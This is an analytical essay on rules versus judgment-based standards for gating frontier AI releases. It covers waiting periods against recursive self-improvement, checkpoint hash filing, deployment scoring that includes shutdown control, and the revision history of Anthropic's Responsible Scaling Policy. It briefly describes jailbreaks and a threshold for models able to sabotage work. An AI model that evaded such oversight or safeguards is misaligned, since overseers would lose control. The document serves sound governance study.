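| Part | What the law would settle | What somebody would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses risk whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Whether the assessment is good enough |
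| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed testers examine models and can block training or release | Whether the results justify a block |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access | What they should look into |
| Speed limit | The company waits before using a new model to improve the next one | Whether the new model is "significantly more capable" |
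| Pacing | Capability thresholds block models without matching gains in safety and security | Which gains match |

The speed limit comes closest to a rule. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Models cannot yet do this on their own, but METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen. During that time, it will not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to research ways to make later models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work.

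The fourteen-day period is as exact as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The terms around it are vaguer, so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a piece of research is about capability or safety.

Because the number is exact, outsiders could quickly work out its effect. Two days after the essay appeared, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the 60-day and 14-day waits in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had earlier written of pacing that might add "an extra year or two".

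Amodei's case for the 14 days is more modest. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes him as saying that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study it. Reece thinks this would be effective. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 kilometres per hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks he should have said slowing to 85. These critics object to the length of the wait, and a longer fixed wait would also be a rule. Gould and Bostock could make their calculation because the proposal gave a specific number, which a promise to wait "as long as necessary" would not have done.

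Amodei does not want to rely on such lines alone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. "Reasonable care" is a standard, which a court would apply after the harm. He also wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This would make treatment somewhat less equal, since the same model could face a different line in each state.

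### A fixed wait with a filed fingerprint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong forum post of 11 November, proposes a more exact waiting period for checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. The developer could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until X calendar days after it filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later check whether the model in use matches the hash on file.

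Suppose a rule requires developers to file a checkpoint's hash at least 10 days before their staff use it. A developer that files on 1 March can start using the checkpoint on 11 March. An auditor can find a breach without judging risk, by checking when the developer filed, when staff first used the checkpoint, and whether the hashes match.

The developer may keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking training of the next checkpoint too, but decided against it because a block would give developers a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in method would build up while training was paused. Since training can continue, a developer could file a new checkpoint every week. If X were 30, staff would soon always have a checkpoint between 30 and 37 days old, so the wait would work as a steady lag rather than a series of stops. The AI Futures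 Project has suggested a much longer lag, under which only AIs trained at least nine months ago could do or assist AI research.

Deciding which models the rule covers still requires some judgment. A model family is covered once any of its checkpoints is above a minimum level of capability and "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. The developer makes the first claim about whether this is so, and is penalized if it later finds that the claim was wrong. annawang leaves the penalty undecided, but if it is small, a developer could gain up to 90 days by claiming that its new model is not substantially more capable.

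In an emergency, the auditor can also release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly patched one could counter it. The body that sets the rules then confirms or revokes the permission. Diver found such exceptions hard to write. If especially fit pilots may fly past sixty, "reasonably healthy" is vague, while "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. annawang avoids some of this difficulty by naming who decides and limiting what they can permit. This is close to Schauer's view of when a rule should give way.

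The rule as worded requires time for testing but sets no pass mark, so a checkpoint could fail every test on the third day and still satisfy the rule on the tenth. Something else would have to keep that checkpoint out of use, probably a decision based on judgment. The right number of days, X, may also change. annawang would start at 10 and possibly rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as problems that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

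### Authorisation by minimum scores

Pass marks are the core of a scheme that Saparning (2026) proposed in *AI Deployment Authorisation* in January. It assesses a deployment, which includes the model, its data, the actions open to it, its human supervisors, its shutdown controls and its intended use. Each deployment gets a score from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

- Risk: the probability and severity of harm
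- Alignment: how well the system's behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulations
- Externality: the effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs
- Control: how reliably people can override the system or shut it down
- Auditability: how complete its logs and records are

Under the default rule for high-risk settings, a deployment passes only if every score reaches its minimum. Suppose a hospital system scores 95, 90, 92, 40 and 88, and the minimum for each is 70. It fails because its Control score is 40, even though its average is 81. An eager reviewer might accept strong scores elsewhere as compensation for an unreliable off switch, but the rule doesn't allow that. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the minimum, so a Control score of 74 with an interval from 66 to 82 would fail.

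Software checks that all the required evidence is present before any scoring begins. If something is missing, the software refuses the application or sends it to a person, depending on the policy. A successful applicant gets a digitally signed certificate that lists the policy version, any conditions and an expiry date. Hospitals and insurers can check the certificate by computer, and the authority can revoke it after a serious incident.

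The scheme leaves much of its content open. Saparning lets each jurisdiction and field of use set its own minimums. Defining the scores is harder. Engineers may be able to measure how often an off switch works, but the difference between an Alignment score of 68 and one of 72 is much less clear. Approval also requires a high score on every dimension, so a high Risk score has to mean that harm is unlikely or mild, even though Saparning defines Risk by the amount of harm. The scheme is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and probably an expensive one, if experts settle the scoring method before anyone builds the system. If assessors instead decide what the scores mean when they see the system, they are applying a standard, even though they record the result as a number.

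The two designs show Diver's trade-off between transparency and congruence. Days are easy to count but only loosely related to danger, whereas Saparning's dimensions are much more closely related to it but much harder to score without judgment.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that a company that sets its own threshold can raise that threshold when a model is about to cross it, without breaking its rule. The rule therefore seems weakest when the company most wants to approve a deployment. According to ARI, the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them in the past two years, and no external requirement stopped them. Anthropic has rewritten its policy more than once, and Parekh reports that Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

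Defenders of rules can reply that a rewrite is at least visible. The Supreme Court can also overrule its precedents, but it normally has to do so openly and give reasons. If Anthropic changed its published 14 days to 7, anyone could compare the two texts. Under a standard such as "acceptable risk", a company could become more lenient without changing the text. ARI's complaint is some evidence for this, since the group needed written commitments to show that developers had retreated from them.

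But visibility restrains a company only if somebody who notices the change can penalize the company for it, and according to ARI the developers went ahead anyway. The reply also covers only the exact parts of a rule. ARI mentions allegations that developers have reinterpreted their requirements, which doesn't change the text. An outsider would see at once that 14 had become 7, but might never learn that Anthropic had read "advance the frontier" narrowly and decided that a new model did not do so.

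A company could make its rules firmer by applying changes only to models it has not yet begun to train, so that it couldn't rewrite a threshold to suit a model awaiting release. A more thorough remedy is to let someone else write the rules. ARI would give the government the final say, and annawang would have a legislative body set X. California's SB 53 is only a partial remedy, since it makes developers follow thresholds that they still write themselves. An outside author has less reason to change a threshold to allow a launch. But it may also know less about the models and take longer to revise the rules, so companies could be bound to a criterion that no longer fits.

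## The case for judging each expansion on its evidence

Rule writers usually have to set the criteria for a deployment gate before the models they will govern exist. People who prefer standards see this as the main problem with fixing criteria in advance. They would have the company or regulator state what it cares about, wait for a model to examine, and then decide from the evidence whether to give that model more users, more autonomy or a new setting.

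### Deciding before the facts are in

Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, is sympathetic to the legal argument for deciding case by case, but he does not reject rules. He thinks rules let people who disagree about much else agree on what the law is. But he takes seriously the complaint that rules are obtuse, because human affairs are too varied for a crude formula and a judge ought to look closely at a dispute before deciding it. Scalia identified the rule of law with general rules, whereas Sunstein thinks it includes some lawmaking at the moment of decision. He also defends casuistry, or reasoning from the particulars of cases, and considers it legitimate for officials and citizens to revise a rule by softening its hard edges.

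A company that fixes its cut-off for the biological weapons gate before training has to guess how it will sell the model, whether the model will be able to run laboratory software, how well the filters will work, and how much help free models will offer by then. Reviewers can test or look up most of this once the model reaches the gate.

Precise rules work better once people have had time to learn what to require. American biosafety guidelines assign biological agents to levels and prescribe containment measures for each, including where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. Schuett and colleagues note that Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on these biosafety levels. But the company specified little of what its higher levels would require, because nobody knew what measures that detailed should be for AI.

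Holden Karnofsky, who described if-then commitments in 2024 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, now thinks that even the dividing line between safe and dangerous may be hard to find. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. After more than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A cut-off placed anywhere in that period of uncertainty would have been a guess.

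A defender of rules can answer that the company should then err on the side of caution and write "no release unless tests show that the risk is low". That may be a sensible policy, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as showing this and how low the risk must be, so most of the policy's content would be decided only when each release is judged.

Cases also differ. The same model may be harmless when used by vetted hospital staff and dangerous as a free download. A detailed rule could handle this variety by giving each setting its own cut-off, but that is expensive. Suppose a company distinguishes six dangers, four kinds of customer, three degrees of autonomy and two forms of access, which makes 144 combinations. If each cut-off costs $50,000 to work out and only ten combinations ever come up, the company has spent $6.7 million on the other 134. Many combinations would share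 an answer, which would reduce the bill, but the company would have to do some of the work to find out which ones.

A standard may even help with varied cases before anyone applies it. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) show in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* that uncertainty about the law, which most writers treat as a drawback, can be useful. Suppose a rule stops every model with a risk score above 70. A developer who lowers a model's score from 79 to 71 still can't release it, but lowering it one more point would allow release. Now suppose developers know only that reviewers will draw the line somewhere between 60 and 80, with every point equally likely. Each point of risk removed within that range then raises the chance of release by five percentage points, so the incentive to reduce risk no longer jumps at a single score.

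Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people work out what a standard requires partly by projecting their own circumstances. A developer whose model designs proteins might therefore expect "acceptable risk" to require more of it than of a developer whose model writes advertisements, and build more filters, although nobody wrote separate requirements. This depends on developers seeing their own circumstances clearly, because one that believes its models are unusually safe will project that belief too.

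Sunstein himself later warned against taking the preference for case-by-case decisions too far. In *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) discusses Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's habit of deciding cases narrowly, on their particular facts, and objects that such rulings leave heavy burdens for whoever decides next and may well produce more errors. He considers a general preference for narrow rulings no more defensible than a general preference for rules. Likewise, a reviewer at a gate who approves one model "on the whole evidence" leaves the next reviewer to start almost from scratch.

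### When work follows the trigger

Karnofsky's main worry about written commitments with fixed triggers is that they redirect a great deal of effort before the trigger is reached, sometimes to the wrong place. He helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and in February 2026 he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready.

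Karnofsky's best example of a commitment that worked concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. Anthropic's policy called for strong resistance to them where a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Engineers had to build fast, cheap filters into the systems that serve customers. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed it without something very like the written policy, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

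The policy worked less well for security. It led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limiting how much data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. The effort also brought in more security staff, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But he asks whether very strong protection for the weights is worth more than less impressive protection against many threats. A threshold that covers only the weights commits the company to the first approach before anyone has compared the two.

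Karnofsky thought the next level was worse. Staff generally understood it to require protecting the company's model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the corresponding capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection by then without halting development, possibly for years, or doing something similarly drastic. Teams therefore had no achievable goal to plan for. The people assessing risk were also under pressure, because finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have had what Karnofsky considered dire consequences for the company and the world. He expects assessments to be more honest when less depends on the result.

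The revised policy divides the functions of the old thresholds among three documents. The policy itself recommends what the whole industry should do to keep risk low, risk reports describe how dangerous the company's models are now, and a roadmap sets goals for the company's staff. Karnofsky wants these goals to be ambitious but achievable, and good for safety in a wide range of circumstances. He aims for the most risk reduction for a given commercial burden.

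Part of this is an objection to strictness rather than to rules. A threshold that the company can't meet in two years makes a poor work plan, but it may work well as a condition for stopping, and many supporters had read it as one. If the company can't yet protect the weights, a strict rule bars it from building the model until it can. Karnofsky rejects that conclusion because he expects less careful rivals to take the lead and politicians to find the alarm unconvincing. He may be right about the rivals, but the same reasoning would count against a reviewer's decision to halt the model under a standard of "acceptable risk".

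Critics of the change also said that a company free to rewrite its policy had never really been bound by it. Some recalled employees presenting the policy as a firm commitment. Karnofsky replies that he had always allowed for escape clauses and never expected one company to stop alone. He adds that revising the policy took about a year of hard work. He grants that the new flexibility would let a less conscientious company do nothing, and that policies of this kind depend on people inside the company who take them seriously. His evidence is first-hand, but he works for the company whose decision he is defending.

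### More than a preference

If "acceptable risk" means only that the chief executive felt comfortable, the standard doesn't constrain the chief executive. The decision needs some structure before anyone can tell whether the chief executive applied the standard or just did what they wanted. Suppose a company has a model that answers chemists' questions and wants to let it order supplies for them.

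Reviewers first need a question that specifies the expansion, the users, the safeguards and the harm. For example, they could ask, "If the model can order supplies for verified university laboratories, with the current filters, how much more likely is someone to obtain the ingredients of a weapon, and is that increase small enough?" The question "Is the model safe?" is too vague, because a reviewer can answer whichever version of it is easiest. Approval for university laboratories doesn't cover private customers, who would need another decision.

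They also need a written argument connecting the evidence to the answer, which engineers call a safety case. It might report that testers tried to place 200 forbidden orders, that the filters missed three, and that suppliers refused all three. The author then has to explain why real attackers would do no better than the testers, and readers can challenge that explanation. Writing it all down also helps the company. Karnofsky worked on the report that justified the May 2025 safeguards, and found that collecting the information in one place made the company much better at seeing its weakest points.

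A named person has to make the decision. If the security team approves the security, the biologists approve the biology and the lawyers approve the contract, a model can pass the gate without anyone having judged the case as a whole. A named person can be questioned about the decision later and can lose their job over it. Preferably, that person's bonus should not depend on the launch.

The company should keep a record of its reasons, including the facts they depend on. In the example, the approval depends on the suppliers' screening, so if a supplier stops screening, the company knows which decision to reopen. Having to record reasons also mildly discourages employees from weakening a safeguard casually, but still lets them change one that no longer makes sense. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic employees discussing a change to the filters often point out that they would have to explain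 it in the next update of the report.

Without outside review, the same few people could choose the question, write the argument and accept it. A useful reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough expertise to notice what the argument leaves out, and freedom to publish a disagreement. Outside review is also the requirement people have the least experience with. Karnofsky calls it both high-stakes and experimental, and defends Anthropic's choice to make it compulsory only at a very high level of capability, arguing that the company can gain experience in the meantime. But until models reach that level, nobody outside the company can insist on a review.

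An outsider can check most of these requirements without judging any risk, for example whether the company published the question before the decision and whether an outside reviewer signed a report. A regulator could therefore impose them as rules and leave only the answer to judgment. That would partly address Scalia's worry about discretion, though a company can follow the whole procedure and still reach a bad decision.

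### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues think governments should start with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge grows. Their principles are close to standards in Kaplow's sense, except that the developer first interprets them by deciding how to comply, and the regulator then checks whether the result is consistent with them.

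They ask how specific a requirement should be at each of three levels: legislation, which a parliament or congress passes; regulation, which an agency issues; and voluntary standards, the technical specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish. Requirements normally become more detailed at each lower level. A law might demand that risks be acceptable, an agency might require tests for biological capabilities, and a specification might set out how to run them. Even voluntary standards can have legal force. In the European Union, a company that follows a specification from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law.

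Schuett and colleagues set an upper limit on how detailed requirements should be by asking whether people understand the risk and whether they know what conduct would reduce it. If the answer to either is no, they favour principles. They usually favour rules when there is a strong need for legal certainty. They also usually favour rules when companies' interests diverge from the public's, unless the regulator can supervise the companies closely enough to trust them with a principle. They decide who should fill in the detail by asking which body has the expertise and information, which can update the text quickly, whose interests fit the purpose of the law, and whether the delegating body can keep control of what it delegates.

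They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023:

| Practice | How specific for now | Who could supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Rather abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Rather abstract at all three levels | Companies, which know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
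| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of weights | In between | Regulators and specification bodies, drawing on national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for the former; specification bodies and companies for more of the latter |
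| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific, except for new problems such as AI agents | Specification bodies, with companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract, less so for outside researchers' access | Government institutes for priorities; companies, academics and civil society for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Specification bodies for objectives; companies for methods |
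| Checking training data | Quite abstract | Companies, perhaps with recommendations from specification bodies |

The practices that most directly affect whether a model gets through a gate (the frameworks, the tests and the safeguards against misuse) are all on the abstract side, but reporting is not. On this analysis, a government could already set fairly precise rules for what a company must disclose about a model while leaving the release decision to judgment. Schuett and colleagues say they are substantially uncertain where many of the practices belong. In 2024, they also found no established best practices for dangerous-capability tests, so their verdicts should change if the tests have improved enough since then.

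The abstract requirements come with extensive supervision. Regulators would need investigative powers and regular reports, might require a safety case before each new deployment, and might keep staff permanently in the developers' offices. They would also need enough discretion to correct practices that violate a principle. Independent organisations would test the models and audit whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would urgently need to hire people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, and eventually be able to make that assessment without outside help. A country that adopted the principles without this supervision would leave the companies to supervise themselves, and Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

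They also assume that frontier developers are few and rich enough to live with legal uncertainty, which seems a safe assumption. Their assumption that regulators can assess a company's practices much more easily than prescribe them is more doubtful. It often holds for what a safety case contains, since an inspector who could never have designed a filter can still see that it missed three orders out of 200. But the worst flaw in a safety case may be a threat that the company never considered, and an inspector needs nearly as much knowledge to notice that gap as to write the list of threats.

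Industries can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. These did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the industry found them burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that AI regulators start out knowing less about the technology than companies do, an important difference from the first nuclear regulators, who knew more because the US military had developed nuclear technology.

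Combining rules and standards is a much older idea. Fon and Parisi trace it to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1776 imagined a deliberately incomplete system of law with two tiers, in which the public learns general standards and judges make rules for individual cases when applying them. Bentham's tiers exist side by side, whereas Schuett and colleagues expect detail to build up over time and eventually reach the developers as well. Under Bentham's arrangement, engineers at a deployment gate would keep working from "acceptable risk" however detailed the reviewers' own rules became.

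### Who would write the rules

Schuett and colleagues expect the approach to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators build up capacity. Neither development obliges anyone to write a rule, and the people who could write one have reasons to wait. A company that has learned which tests are reliable loses flexibility if it turns them into a binding cut-off. A regulator who publishes a cut-off will take the blame if a model below it does harm, whereas under "acceptable risk" much of the blame falls on the company. Specification bodies can be slow when many parties must agree, and industry may dominate them. Whoever does write the rule does all the work of specifying it, while everyone who no longer has to guess shares the benefit.

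So far, events give this objection some support. California requires a framework and leaves the thresholds to the developer. Anthropic moved in the other direction by turning what had looked like its own commitments into recommendations for the industry.

One reply is that a company gains from a rule that forces its rivals to do what it already does. If it has paid for filters and lost customers because the filters blocked harmless requests, a legal duty to run such filters removes its disadvantage. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers are much readier to require practices that developers already follow, and he hopes more of these will become law. He is also willing to list specific safeguards for the level of risk that Anthropic has had to deal with, which suggests that experience does produce rules. But the practices he has in mind don't slow companies down. Few companies would volunteer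 to delay a profitable model before the law required it, so the costliest requirements may stay vague the longest.

A legislature could instead require an agency to start making the standard more specific. The Oregon court did roughly this when it stopped the liquor board from refusing licences until the board gave "public interest" a more specific meaning. For AI, a law could start with "acceptable risk" and set a date by which the agency must publish a cut-off for biological weapons or explain in public why it can't yet write one. The agency could keep giving explanations, but it would have to defend each one, and outsiders could compare it with what companies by then treated as settled in their safety cases.

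The agency would also have to choose carefully which decisions to learn from. Schauer has argued that a concrete case can distort the law a court makes from it if most cases the new rule will cover are different. If the first ten models through a gate only answer questions, a cut-off based on them may be useless for an eleventh that can place orders. Before adopting the rule, the agency should test it on kinds of model and uses that haven't yet come up for a decision.

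## How quickly written criteria go out of date

A cut-off that fits every model on sale today may fit none of next year's. Kaplow argues that how easily a law can change is a design choice. A legislature can let an agency amend a list of banned chemicals within a week, or require a vote in both chambers. He is responding to the usual view that standards are easier to keep current because whoever applies "excessive speed" or "acceptable risk" can draw on the latest knowledge. A standard can also become outdated if courts keep following an old decision about what "hazardous" means.

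A short-lived rule isn't necessarily a failure. It may have governed many decisions before it expired, and its drafters may have dropped it for reasons that would also have led them to drop a standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case to examine because it is the oldest frontier safety framework and the company has logged every change.

### Nine versions in under three years

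Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces, to deal with dangers that did not exist yet. The policy relied on if-then commitments and grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic hoped to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

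The first version set some exact requirements. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, spend 1% of computing power on drawing out their full abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer so that a test would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the date of each version, from which one can work out how long each lasted:

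| Version | In force from | Days until the next | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | An argument that a model is well short of a threshold replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
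| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | AI research threshold clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | (current) | AI research threshold revised again |

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the newest. The eight earlier versions lasted 128 days on average, but this average is a poor guide to how long a criterion lasts, because some versions made few changes that matter at a deployment gate. The two big rewrites came 13 months after version 1.0 and 16 months after version 2.0.

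Going by Anthropic's release announcements, five models came out under version 1.0: Claude 2.1, three Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three came out under version 2.0 and none in the six weeks of version 2.1. At least seven, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, came out in the nine months of version 2.2. With the made-up figures used earlier, a $3 million rule needs six releases to break even. A rule in force only during version 1.0 would have fallen one release short, while one in force only during version 2.2 would have paid for itself. Versions 3.0 to 3.3 each lasted long enough for one or two releases at most.

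A criterion can also survive a new version or change several times between big rewrites. The threshold for automated AI research has had five wordings:

- In October 2024, it covered AI systems that can significantly advance AI development.
- In March 2025, Anthropic split it into the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work and the ability to accelerate progress dramatically.
- In February 2026, one threshold replaced both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
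- In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities, since readers could also have taken the wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity.
- In July 2026, it ruled out the case where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is constant or slowing.

The first four wordings lasted 158 days on average. But the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons kept the same wording from version 3.0 to version 3.4. A model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help" such people. That phrase has probably lasted because it is vague enough for Anthropic to change its tests and its view of what counts as significant without changing the text.

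The latest wording of the research threshold had been in effect for only 125 days when it was first used. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this with good reason, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research that caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned against that view.

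A threshold has served its purpose as a warning once a model crosses it, but it is of little use for later decisions. If AI progress stays this fast, stronger models will all exceed the threshold, and the company will need another criterion to tell acceptable releases from unacceptable ones.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The biggest change in February 2026 was that Version 3.0 left out this commitment and the promise to pause that it implied.

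The old commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 also dropped the escalating safety levels for future models. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promised to make a full written case for the safety of a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and stopped mentioning cyberattacks, without explaining why.

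The company kept its ASL-3 protections against model theft and misuse, the officer who oversees the policy, and the channel for staff to report violations. It added the risk reports, the safety roadmap, and a threshold for models with enough access and ability to sabotage important work.

Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, Anthropic will at least match their overall safety, delaying if it has to. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic concedes that it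 will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgment.

### Why the criteria changed

Anthropic gave up some criteria because it could not specify them. Its tests in one area were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give such predictions with confidence, and it relied on rough ones instead. In version 2.0, it replaced the fixed buffer with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect a model.

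Anthropic had the same trouble with the higher safety levels. Its promise to define tests one level ahead was sensible because it set a deadline for describing levels that nobody could describe yet. But Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. In version 3.0 it gave up on listing controls for future levels, an approach it had come to consider "overly rigid", and asked for strong arguments instead. Anthropic sees a drawback in this, since developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

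Anthropic found that new research could make particular testing methods obsolete, and that its most accurate tests changed often. The clearest case is biology, where by early 2026 its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so passing no longer gave much information about the danger. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in, so a cut-off based on a trial would already be a generation behind when it was set.

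Kaplow's point about design applies here. One reason Anthropic gave for dropping fixed tests in version 2.0 of its policy was that they changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. The board could instead have kept the rule and let a testing committee replace the tests, with a published notice each time. In the first year, staff replaced some placeholder tests of a model's ability to act on its own, and the company later conceded that one could read the policy as requiring a formal update for such a change. The tests were going out of date in any case, but requiring board approval made this much more of a problem.

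The three-month testing interval failed simply because it was too short. Anthropic missed it once, by three days, and said the delay had allowed better testing. It found that the short interval pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. Advocates of rules can fairly count this as a success, since the new interval was as easy to check as the old one.

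A company has a reason to prefer a standard to a rule, at least for a while, when nobody knows what rule to write or when a test will soon be useless. Version 2.0 was deliberately less prescriptive about tests and safeguards, which is the better choice under Fon and Parisi's model.

Anthropic ended the implied pause for a different reason, the worry about less careful rivals that Karnofsky described. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from national security agencies.

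This has no bearing on the choice between rules and standards. The commitment Anthropic dropped was itself a standard, since somebody had to judge what "acceptable levels" meant, so critics are wrong to treat version 3.0 as proof that rules can't survive in AI. The wording had not become obsolete, and no new research had made it harder to apply. Anthropic would have had the same reason to abandon a numerical cut-off.

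The three causes are hard to separate completely. Anthropic says that unclear evidence about biological risk weakened its case for action by other companies, which made acting alone more burdensome. A company that finds a rule burdensome also has a reason to say it can't be specified, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account.

### GovAI's assessment

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but warmed to it as they studied it. Their main worry was that it dropped the commitment to pause. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They think the reaction would be weaker if the company acknowledged unacceptable risk in a risk report and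 then justified the release.

They were less troubled than some critics, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who thought the commitment was binding. They also fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises and skip the new reports.

Most of the proposals are for more rules. Anthropic could commit to a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or require the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. These rules would be easy to specify, and new testing methods would hardly affect them. A minimum of fifty safety staff may turn out to be too low, but it won't become meaningless when someone invents a better way to train models.

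In the policy's favour, Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise Anthropic won't follow. They considered two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which by its own reasoning would have let less careful companies move ahead. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund also value the reports on models that only Anthropic's staff use, and point out that the company lowered none of its existing protections.

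They don't expect any current framework to remain fit for purpose, and they want companies to keep revising. That is reasonable advice for testing methods but less reassuring for promises, because a company free to revise everything can drop a burdensome promise as easily as an outdated test. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

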